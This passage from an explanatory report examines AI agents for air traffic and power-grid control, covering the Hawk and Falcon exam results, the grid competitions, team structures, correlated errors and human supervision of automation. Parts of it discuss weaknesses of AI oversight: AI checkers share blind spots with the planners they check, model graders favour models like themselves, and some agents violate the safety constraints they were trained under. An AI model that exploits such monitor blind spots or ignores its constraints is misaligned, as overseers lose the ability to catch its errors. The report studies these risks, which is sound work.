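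The agents train in a digital twin, a simulation that draws on operational data to match the real airspace. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the twin, which covers the 32 sectors of the London Area Control Centre and has records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. A user picks one or more sectors for an agent to control, and the twin replays recorded flights outside them. When an aircraft enters the agent's sector, the simulator takes over and the aircraft responds to the agent's instructions. Two real aircraft of the same type can climb and descend quite differently, depending on their weight, airline and crew, so the simulator draws each aircraft's performance at random from a model of past flights. A single sector runs about 50 times faster than real time, which lets agents learn by trial and error.

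On a week of traffic from July 2019, the twin's best single prediction of a Boeing 737-800's descent rate was off by an average of 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard industry model. An error of 566 feet per minute that lasted two minutes would still exceed the 1,000 feet of vertical separation that controllers must keep. An agent that relies too heavily on its predictions will therefore sometimes be wrong by a dangerous amount.

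Carvell and colleagues tested the agents by adapting the basic course that NATS gives its trainee controllers, which follows the UK regulator's requirements. Trainees spend five months on the course and practise on about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Agents can run the practice exercises as often as they like but, like the trainees, never see the exam exercises beforehand. In the exam, an agent controls three simulated half-hours of traffic while an instructor watches and writes a report on each. An assessor then uses the three reports together to grade four competencies, and the agent must be satisfactory in all four to pass.

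Instructors' opinions are a useful measure only if instructors agree with each other. Carvell and colleagues replayed 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors mark each one separately. Agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), well above chance, and it was as high for agents as for trainees. An agent could still do better with one instructor than with another.

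The exam tested two agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its developers drew from training materials and expert interviews. Falcon is an optimizer. It represents each aircraft's path as a series of points and altitudes, then adjusts the paths to find an efficient set that is safe and brings every aircraft to its agreed exit.

| Competency | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
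|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Neither agent let two aircraft get too close, so software that only counted losses of separation would have given both a perfect safety score. The agents failed on safety because NATS teaches controllers to ensure separation, a stricter standard. Each instruction has to leave the aircraft safe even if the controller says nothing more, regardless of the wind or how slowly a pilot reacts. If an aircraft needs to climb through the altitude of another that is crossing its path, a trained controller stops it 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until the two have passed, even if a prediction shows the climb finishing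 in good time. In Hawk's 90 minutes of runs, the assessor noted one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

An optimizer has an incentive to use up the extra margin if its objective includes only the minimum distance. Falcon also lost marks on controlling because it tended to choose highly optimized paths over orderly, repeatable ones.

*Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview by CANSO, the trade body for air navigation providers, gives another reason for one agent's failure. Richard Cannon, who leads the research at NATS, said the team had reduced how far ahead the agent planned so that it could keep up with a live exam, and it then struggled with long-term planning and teamwork. He concluded that the design was sound and the problem was processing power. That may explain the poor marks for planning, but it explains the safety marks less well. Hawk's improvement by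 August also followed changes to its logic, which now identified conflicts earlier and moved aircraft into position ahead of time. A system that planned for all 32 sectors at once would face the same trade-off between speed and how far ahead it plans, with many more aircraft.

Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to a passing grade. But the basic course is only the first stage of a controller's training, and the agents took a reduced version that did not require them to speak on the radio. The exercises fixed the agreements with neighboring sectors in advance, so the agents never had to negotiate with another controller to resolve a conflict.

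Each agent also ran only one sector. Hawk and Falcon are therefore local rather than central systems, although Falcon centrally optimizes for the aircraft inside its sector. Their results show how far software has come as a replacement for one controller, but give little evidence about what a single system for the whole airspace would gain or lose.

Controllers have since watched both agents at work in a simulated sector. The displays showed which aircraft each agent considered relevant to its next decision, and Falcon's display also showed its plans. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, report that the controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling. Hawk, for example, treated one aircraft as a risk to another because it was catching up, though at only 12 knots. The controllers found Falcon harder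 to follow because it showed plans for every aircraft, which one of them called "a lot to interpret". These preliminary findings suggest that joint planning makes supervision harder, because the more aircraft a plan covers, the more a supervisor has to take in before overruling any part of it.

### The live trial planned for 2026

The partners planned a "shadow" trial for 2026, which the journalists Karp and Iannotta described in the magazine *Aerospace America*. An agent would receive live data on UK air traffic through a one-way link and send instructions to simulated copies of the aircraft. Researchers would compare its decisions with those of the controllers handling the real aircraft. In an earlier trial with recorded traffic, an agent controlled the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while human controllers handled the layer above. The Turing Institute called the results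 "promising".

There is no public sign that the live trial took place. Keane, Pepper and colleagues still listed it as an aim in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), and wrote that the capability to handle live data was in development. NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026), a March account of two awards that Bluebird had won, does not mention the trial. Two papers that Bluebird researchers published in November do not mention it either. Procter and Rouncefield write in one of them, *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (2026), that the details of how air traffic control might use such agents "remain unspecified". They expect either an agent that runs a sector under a controller's supervision or one that makes recommendations a controller can reject.

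The first practical use of the twin's technology was with people. NATS (2026) used it in autumn 2025 to help assess trainee controllers.

### The power-network competitions

Grid researchers have compared many more agents, though on simpler tasks. From 2019 to 2023, the French grid operator RTE and its partners ran the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions, in which software replaced control-room engineers on a simulated grid. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition, which drew over 300 participants.

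Each scenario covers a week in five-minute steps. At every step the agent receives data on the flow on each line and the production and consumption at each point. It can do nothing, change the output of power plants or switch connections to reroute power. Switching is cheap and changing plant output is expensive, but there are more than 70,000 possible switching actions, and one that relieves a line now may cause trouble hours later. A line that stays overloaded for too long disconnects, which can start a cascade. The scenario ends as soon as any customer loses power.

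Each week was scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as an agent that does nothing, 80 for keeping the power on throughout, and up to 100 for also doing it cheaply. The final score was the average over 24 weeks that the participants had not seen. In one track, an opponent cut power lines during the week, and the other tested agents on unfamiliar mixes of renewable and conventional power.

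A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both tracks, with 59.26 points against the opponent and 51.06 on the unfamiliar power mixes. The organizers regarded 25 points, the score of their own hand-written expert system, as decent. Any completed week earns at least 80 points, so the winning team's system must have had blackouts in some weeks. The track with the opponent used a smaller network, so the higher score there doesn't show that attacks were easier to handle than unfamiliar power mixes.

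### Attacks and unplanned outages

The opponent in 2020 picked one of the most heavily loaded lines and cut it at a random time. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) describes the 2021 edition, in which attacks came about once a day on average and never more than one at a time.

Training against such attacks appears to help. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) compares agents from the 2020 competition, which had trained against an opponent, with an agent from an earlier competition that had no opponent. The earlier agent's score fell much more under attack. The newer agents also scored higher than it in the earlier competition. Carlson and Doyle's forest model suggested that protection against surprises somewhat reduces everyday performance, but this comparison shows no such loss. However, different teams built the agents,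 so the newer ones may simply have been better designed.

Researchers have since made the attacks harsher. In the largest test grid in *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026), the opponent can cut up to three lines in one step, at most one in each of three areas. This is harder than a single outage, but it excludes the loss of several lines in the same area, which storms and wildfires often cause.

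On small grids, agents can now avoid nearly all blackouts. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) tested an agent on a grid with 14 substations. The agent searches several moves ahead, like the game-playing program AlphaZero. A full run had 8,064 steps, or four weeks at the competitions' pace. At its best, the agent kept the grid running for an average of 98.43% of that time, compared with 91.8% for the best agent that did not look ahead and 10.5% with no action taken.

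A survival figure of 98.43% still falls well short of real operation. If failed runs ended halfway through on average, about one run in 32 ended in a blackout, which would mean a blackout every two and a half years. Real transmission networks also have thousands of nodes, and Zetto and colleagues chose the small grid partly because 14 substations already allow 405 switching actions.

They also varied what the agent could see. An agent that saw only how heavily each line was loaded learned faster than one that received every measurement, and lasted 7,340 steps at its peak, compared with 7,287. On this grid, the extra measurements mostly made learning harder, although many arguments for central control assume that more data produces better plans.

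In *RL2Grid* (2025), a set of standard grid tests, some agents that were trained under explicit constraints against overloading lines violated those constraints more severely than agents trained without them. The suggested explanation is that the constraints made the whole task harder to learn. An operator who adds a safety rule to an agent's training still has to check whether the agent follows it.

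Developers are also adapting such agents to assist people. The EU-funded project AI4REALNET has released an open-source assistant called AINETUS. According to Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, it helps identify and manage congestion on transmission grids. A presentation by AI4REALNET (2026) lists several learning agents and an alarm function among AINETUS's parts.

### One agent or a team

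A single agent can control a whole grid, or each substation can have its own agent, and experiments have produced conflicting results about which design works better. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025), van der Sar and colleagues found that a single agent and a team both reached the best possible score on a five-node network, but the single agent learned faster. *PowerNet* (2020) reported better results from local agents on a small simulated grid with 20 generators. The central agent learned poorly because the amount of data it had to process grew with the network, while each local agent's share stayed the same. Network size may explain the difference, but the two experiments also used different tasks and methods.

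A team of local agents may still need a coordinator. In its basic form, the simulator used in the competitions allows a change at only one substation per step, so something has to decide which agent acts. Fabrizio et al. (2025), in *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, explain that simultaneous changes could interact unpredictably and make the grid unstable.

The broadest comparison of team structures is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, published by Yubin Kim, Ken Gu and colleagues in December 2025. It tested language models on tasks unrelated to power grids, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately without communicating. In a centralized team, a coordinator assigns work and checks the results. In a decentralized team, the members discuss the task as equals. A hybrid team combines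 a coordinator with discussion among members. The researchers ran 180 combinations of model, team and task, giving each the same tools and the same limit on how much text it could read and write.

The table shows how two of the teams' scores differed from those of a single agent.

| Task | Centralized team | Decentralized team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +75% |
| Research on the web | +0.2% | +9% |
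| Office tasks | −1% | +6% |
| Planning how to craft items in the game Minecraft | −50% | −41% |

Teams did well at financial analysis because its parts can be done separately. One agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. In the crafting task, each step changes which materials are left for the next, so agents that split the work lose track of the situation and spend much of their budget on messages. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on the crafting task, and independent agents did worst, with a drop of 70%.

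The researchers also estimated how much each structure multiplied errors compared with a single agent. The factor was 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized ones and 4.4 for centralized ones. A coordinator thus caught many errors that independent agents passed on. Single agents already failed many of the tasks, so a factor of 17.2 can't mean that 17 times as many tasks failed. These factors are better read as a ranking of the structures than as forecasts of accidents.

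The experiment's "centralized" team resembles a command center with staff. A central optimizer that computes one plan for a whole network is more like the experiment's single agent. By analogy, the crafting result favors a single planner where decisions depend tightly on each other, as in rescheduling trains on a busy line, and the financial result favors a team with a coordinator where regions affect each other little. The experiment involved no physical network, however. The models also date from 2025, and teamwork helped less or not at all once a single agent could solve about 45% of a task's cases by itself, so stronger models may gain less from teams on the same tasks.

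### Whether separate programs fail together

A coordinator, a second opinion or a backup can catch an error only if it doesn't make the same one. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification but did not cooperate. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the experiment began.

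Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the average version failed only about 700 times. But on 1,255 inputs two or more versions failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake, while others had made different mistakes that affected the same inputs because those inputs posed a harder problem.

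The published counts also show how much additional programs would have helped. When one version failed, another had about a 1.8% chance of failing on the same input, compared with 0.07% on an average input. A majority vote among three versions would have failed about 37 times in a million, a 19-fold improvement on a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed only about once in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk more than thirtyfold. Critics objected that the programmers were students and that a more careful process would have produced fewer shared faults. They may be right, but the experiment still showed that programs written separately do not necessarily fail independently.

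Language models have more in common than those programs did, since their developers train them on much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

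In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for chance agreement. They also had models grade other models' answers, and the graders gave models similar to themselves higher scores than the quality of the answers justified.

These results bear on a natural proposal for central coordination, having a second AI check the first one's plans. Suppose a planner makes a serious error in 5% of its plans, and a checker misses 5% of such errors. Only one plan in 400 would then have an undetected error. If the two share enough blind spots that the checker misses half of the planner's errors, the figure becomes one in 40. The checker's score on a general test would not reveal this, because the risk depends on how it does on the cases the planner gets wrong. Choosing the most accurate checker available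 may even increase the overlap, if accurate models tend to make the same errors. A backup that takes over when the planner crashes has a similar weakness if an unusual input caused the crash, since the backup will receive the same input.

A checker that works by a different method should share fewer errors with the planner. For example, a conventional power-flow calculation can test a learned agent's switching plan, and a person can form a judgment before seeing the recommendation. But systems that use different methods can still have the same weakness. Hawk follows expert rules and Falcon searches for optimal paths, yet both failed the same part of the exam because they kept aircraft apart without ensuring that the aircraft would stay apart. If they fail in the same situations, neither would be much use as a check on the other.

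### What a simulator cannot show

In the 2020 grid competition, the ten best teams on each track all had their agents simulate actions before taking them. The competition's simulator then determined what happened. Simulating actions first is a sensible way to catch bad decisions, but it can't reveal an error in the simulator. If the simulator has the wrong value for how much current a line can carry, the agent's check and the competition's score will be wrong in the same way.

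The agents in that competition also saw the complete state of the grid at every step. Control rooms sometimes have to work with a broken meter or a switch that doesn't respond, and the competition's scores don't measure how an agent handles such faults. Pepper and colleagues likewise leave to future work both radio failures and aircraft that enter the airspace without permission. Keane and colleagues are assembling evidence that Bluebird's twin is accurate enough for its purpose, but do not yet claim to have shown that it is.

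Even a shadow trial with live data would depend on the simulator after the first few minutes. When the agent turns a simulated aircraft that the real controller leaves on course, the simulated traffic starts to differ from the real traffic. From then on, the simulator's model determines whether the agent's choice turns out well.

Running more simulations cannot make up for events that the simulator leaves out. To show with 95% confidence that an agent is at least as safe as today's rate of one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours, researchers would need roughly two billion hours without a collision, about three times as many. UK controllers handle up to 8,000 aircraft a day. If each spends an hour in the simulated airspace, one copy of the twin running at ten times real speed would need about 67 years, while a thousand copies would need less than a month, at an affordable computing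 cost. But those hours would count as evidence only if radio failures, misheard instructions and storms occurred in the simulation as often, and in the same combinations, as in reality. The rarest combinations may not appear even once in the records of 20 million flights.

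## Experiments on people supervising automation

A second program may miss the same problems as the planner, so many designs rely on a person to catch the planner's errors and take over when it fails. Researchers have tested people in this role for decades, mostly with ordinary automation rather than AI. How well people do this depends a lot on what they do while the automation is working.

### Bainbridge's argument

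The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. Often this means watching the automation and taking over when it can't cope.

Taking over requires skill, and Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may handle the process like a beginner. Taking over also requires an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing and what it will do next. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act without it. An air traffic controller who took over a sector from a failed optimizer would have only minutes before some aircraft needed instructions.

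Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

She also saw a contradiction in asking people to check a computer that makes better decisions than they do. The operator cannot repeat the calculation in time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Checking in more detail would require the computer to work at a speed and by methods that a person can follow, even if other methods are more efficient. The controllers who found Falcon's many planned paths hard to interpret faced a similar problem.

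Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects until it no longer can. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A network with a smooth fallback makes this difficult, since operators may not notice that anything has gone wrong.

Her paper is a short argument based mainly on process plants and flight decks, and it includes no experiments. Later experiments have tested parts of the argument.

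### Catching wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems the machine did not flag. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) measured how often people follow wrong advice in a simulated control room.

The researchers trained 56 engineering students to look after the life-support system of a space capsule. When an alarm went off, the student had to find the cause of the fault and order the right repair while doing two small side tasks. One group of 14 worked without help. The other three groups had a software aid that named the cause of each fault, and in two of those groups the aid did more than diagnose. Students could check every diagnosis against the system's readings, and the researchers warned them to do so because the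 aid could be wrong.

Over two hours, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly. It then misdiagnosed the nineteenth.

| What the aid did | Correct diagnoses of the first 18 faults | Students who misdiagnosed the last fault |
|---|---|---|
| No aid | 91% | 1 of 14 |
| Named the cause | About 100% | 6 of 14 |
| Named the cause and listed the right actions | About 100% | 7 of 14 |
| Named the cause and acted once the student agreed | About 100% | 5 of 14 |

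Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, seven had skipped part of the check, but 11 had opened every reading needed to show that the aid was wrong. The 18 spent less time on each reading than the students who caught the error, so some of them apparently looked at the readings without taking them in. A log showing that an operator opened the right screens is therefore poor evidence that the operator checked the plan.

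Across all 19 faults, students with the aid still misdiagnosed fewer, about 0.4 each compared with about 1.7 for students without it. If people kept accepting 43% of wrong diagnoses, the aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before they did better without it. However, this calculation treats all faults as equally serious. The aid would look worse if the faults it got wrong were the most dangerous ones.

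The experiment was too small to show whether automation bias increases as the aid does more. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a true rate of 36% from one of 50% would take about 180 people per group. Manzey and colleagues review an experiment with pilots that did find a difference. One aid told the pilots whether ice had formed on the wing or the tail, while another also recommended a response. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse than without any aid, and their performance fell further with the aid that recommended a response.

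In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) simulated airspace where pilots share responsibility for keeping aircraft apart, and gave experienced air traffic controllers a tool that detects conflicts between aircraft. The controllers performed better and had less mental work when the tool was reliable. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting one particular conflict than when they worked without it.

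People check less when checking takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels that an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct wrong labels if that took extra work or if they viewed AI favorably. The students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment looked at 98% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults but completed only 91% of the necessary steps for the most complex ones. A plan for a whole network would take far more work to check than any of these faults.

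Time pressure makes thorough checking even harder. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to oversee an AI that had graded 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found it ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for borderline cases or the kinds of answers the AI tended to grade badly. The supervisor of a central optimizer would also have to choose what to check, and need to know where the optimizer was likely to be wrong.

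### Taking over after a breakdown

In an experiment published in 1995, people did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, which then failed. Those who were less aware of the situation took longer to make decisions after the failure. Their awareness depended strongly on how much control they had kept while the system was working.

Manzey and colleagues also switched off their aid at the end and measured how long the capsule's oxygen stayed outside its target range during faults. Compared with before they had used the aid, students whose aid had only given advice did better, probably because of practice, while those whose aid had acted for them did slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues call this evidence weak. Students in all the groups still diagnosed faults about as accurately as before, but they had used the aid for only two hours.

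A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared different degrees of automation. The steps of a task are gathering data, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation is higher when a machine does more of a step or takes on later steps. The results are rank correlations, which are +1 when more automation always goes with more of the quantity measured and −1 when it always goes with less.

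| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The meta-analysis supports Bainbridge's broad claim that automation helps in routine work but leaves people less able to cope when it fails. It also concludes that the danger is greatest when automation moves from analyzing a situation to choosing the action. Among experiments that included this shift, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown.

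The −0.90 comes from only two experiments, both by the same Berlin group. One of them, the life-support experiment, found no visible difference in takeover between students whose aid recommended actions and those whose aid only named the cause. Takeover was worse only among students whose aid carried out the actions. The evidence for keeping people active is therefore stronger than the evidence about which step they should keep.

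One experiment in the meta-analysis even found that people did better at taking over after using a more automated aid, which acted on its own unless they vetoed it. They had spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses. But the fixed time allowed for a veto also changed the time pressure, and participants improved a lot with practice, so the cause is unclear.

### Whether a person improves on the machine

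An organisation deciding whether to keep a person in charge also needs to know how the person and machine together compare with the machine alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread among individuals.

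People working with AI performed 0.64 better than people working alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person lowered performance by 0.54. When the person was better, the pair beat the person alone by 0.46. In more than 95% of these human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

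In one experiment, people working alone were right about which hotel reviews were fake 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People overruled the AI's correct answers more often than they corrected its wrong ones. In the same experiment, people classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. People must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every hundred pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI.

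The pattern has held with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyze 420 newer papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with generative AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35. The human checks on the agents' work were small, but the results are close to those of the earlier review, which did not use such agents.

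For ordinary planning over a whole network, a central optimizer would probably be better than its supervisor, which is the case where adding a person lowered performance. But these experiments measure average performance, and an operator may be there mainly to stop a rare, very costly error. Suppose a share e of the optimizer's plans contain a serious error. The supervisor catches a share c of those and replaces them with sound plans, but also rejects a share w of the good plans. If a missed error costs L times as much as a needless rejection, the supervisor helps when

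c × e × L > w × (1 − e)

In the life-support experiment, students caught 57% of the wrong diagnoses. A supervisor might catch the same share of errors from an optimizer that makes one serious error in a thousand plans. If rejecting a good plan did as much harm as missing an error, the supervisor's overrides would do more good than harm only if they rejected fewer than about one good plan in 1,750. If a missed error did 100 times as much harm, the limit would be about one in 17. As the optimizer improves, the supervisor has to reject a smaller share of good plans to stay within the limit, unless the remaining errors are also more harmful.

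### Remedies that researchers have tested

Evidence on whether explanations help people work with AI is mixed. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations had no significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 review, people gained more from AI that explained itself, but the studies differed in many other ways, so the explanations may not have caused the gain. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier work, which found that explanations can make people rely on AI too much, and that they reduce overreliance only when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem. A grid operator can test a proposed switching action in a simulator, so it helps to be told which line the action is meant to relieve. An explanation of why one railway timetable is cheaper than millions of others would be much harder to check.

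More information also won't help operators who don't take it in. Eleven of the students opened all the necessary readings and still accepted the wrong diagnosis.

Less evidence supports displaying the machine's confidence. In *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* (1994), people were more likely to accept a wrong decision when the machine displayed high confidence, and they looked at fewer pieces of information. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying confidence had no significant average effect. A confidence display is useful only if the confidence is low when the machine is wrong, but an optimizer with a faulty model of the network may report high confidence in a bad plan.

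According to the research that *Trusting the Tool* summarizes, people over-rely on recommendations less when they decide before seeing them. Deciding first also keeps their errors more independent of the machine's, but it takes more time. Bainbridge described a study in which a computer aid made performance worse, because operators made the decision themselves anyway and checking the computer added to their work. A dispatcher could decide first about one delayed train, but nobody could draw up a plan for 32 sectors to compare with the optimizer's. For large plans, the method would have to be limited to a few local decisions.

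The evidence most strongly supports giving the person part of the task, though much of it is indirect. Only three experiments in the 2024 review assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. On average, the pair did better than either alone, but the gain was not statistically significant. In the much larger 2026 review, dividing the work was associated with bigger gains over people alone and with better results relative to whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that this is a correlation and recommend controlled experiments.

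How work is divided between people and automation seems to affect performance. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), people recovered less well from a failure when the automation had been carrying out the actions. Having the person and the computer generate options together also hurt performance. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets while the pilot controlled firing. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task this way than under full automation.

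Air traffic controllers could instead handle some flights entirely themselves. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (de Rooij, 2025) tested this in simulators with professional controllers from the Maastricht center, which handles traffic above 24,500 feet over Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and part of Germany. The center is developing a system in which software fully controls simple, routine flights while human controllers keep the complex ones. Each aircraft then has one controller, human or machine, and the human controllers still do the full job for some of the traffic.

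In the first experiment, controllers chose which flights to hand over and mostly ignored the software's suggestions. Most rejected a division by area, with the software running one sector and the controller another, and preferred to divide flights by how the flights interacted. In the final and most realistic experiment, dividing flights by interaction was slightly more efficient than a simpler division by traffic flow, and controllers again preferred it. They disagreed somewhat about how complex individual flights were but reliably agreed on the simplest and most complex ones, so a division may not need tailoring to each controller.

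These results show that controllers will accept a shared airspace and can work in it, but not how well they would notice an error in a flight that the software was handling, or take over all the software's flights at once. De Rooij also found that human-controlled and software-controlled flights come into conflict more often unless the software can give the same instructions as controllers and follow the same agreements with neighboring sectors. If software takes all the simple flights, the controller's remaining work may become more intense, which is one of Bainbridge's original concerns.

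Some grid operators already use a less ambitious division of work, in which the AI tool GridOptions proposes plans and the operators keep full control over which one to choose and how to carry it out. But Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe the use of such tools in transmission control rooms as still at an early stage.

Seeing an aid fail can also help people supervise it, whatever the display looks like. In earlier versions of the life-support experiment, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. People who had never seen the aid fail, for example in training, were more likely to rely on it without checking it properly.

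### How far the laboratory results carry over

Most of the participants were not professionals. Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis, and recent studies often have similar samples. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) tested AI support in a simulated chemical plant with 92 people whose average age was 25. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) used a classroom experiment in which each participant played three stock-management games, each with a different combination of optimizer, language model and human control.

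It is unclear whether professionals rely on automation more or less than students do. In *Leading the Convoy*, a military sample saw less risk in a simulated task than a civilian sample did and found it less demanding. Somewhat fewer of the military participants relied on the automated tool, but that difference could have been due to chance. Metzger and Parasuraman's results with controllers show that experience does not fully protect people from the risks of relying on automation.

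The sessions also last only hours, while a control-room operator may work with the same system for years. Even the life-support experiment, which took two days, could not show how supervision changes once the work becomes routine, or what happens to skills people stop using.

Failures are also much more frequent in experiments than in service, because researchers need to observe them within a short session. The life-support aid was wrong once in 19 faults. An optimizer that gave bad advice that often would probably not stay in use for long. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Experiments with frequent errors may therefore underestimate how often an operator would miss the first error in years.

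Control rooms have defenses that many experiments leave out, such as colleagues who may notice what one operator misses. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results from simpler tasks can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. Like Perrow, they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, and they would rather derive design principles from research in complex settings. Studying a central optimizer this way would mean testing experienced operators in their usual teams, on a realistic network, with faults they have no reason to expect that day.

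## Studies of skill loss and of training that prevents it

Operators who supervise software for years and rarely do the work by hand risk skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. This is a particular concern when they must also take over if the software fails. Most of the evidence comes from pilots, soldiers and doctors. Researchers have barely studied skill decay in air traffic controllers and do not seem to have measured it in grid operators.

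### How fast skills fade

When air traffic collapsed in March 2020, Austria's air traffic service wanted to know how long its controllers would stay proficient. Vink (2020) reviewed more than 30 pieces of research in *The risk of Skill Degradation during the Covid-19 Crisis for Austro Control* and concluded that unused skills decline over 3 to 18 months, fastest at the start.

| Skill | Time without use before it fades |
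|---|---|
| Recently learned procedures | 2 weeks to 2 months or more |
| Procedures with many variables, or rarely used ones such as stacking aircraft in a holding pattern | 3 to 6 months or more |
| Automatic handling of displays and controls | 6 to 9 months or more |
| Core job skills | 12 months or more |

These figures are informed estimates. Almost all the research behind them covered either single skills or overall performance, much of it in soldiers, medical staff or university students. Vink expected the newly qualified and the oldest controllers to be most at risk.

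EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, also expects people to lose procedural skills first, especially for procedures with many steps (*Safety Issue Report*, 2021). Complex skills may last longer if people have practised them thoroughly. Even a small loss can matter in an emergency, because steps that used to be automatic now take attention needed elsewhere. EASA warns that people may overestimate how much skill they still have, and that research on complex skills in aviation is limited.

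Many studies have examined simpler skills. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 1,344 results from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Controllers and grid operators depend more on keeping track of a changing situation, and the best evidence on that skill comes from studies of pilots.

### What airline pilots keep and lose

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator for about five hours with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, and all had trained thoroughly in hand-flying by instruments. But only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a system that works out which control movements to make, switched off. None practised navigating without the flight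 computer.

The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. While descending toward the airport without either aid, they strayed off course on one of 48 assignments and missed the assigned altitude by more than 300 feet on five of 48. With the autopilot on, they missed the altitude once. They did worse during an abandoned landing, the busiest phase, missing 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flying conditions.

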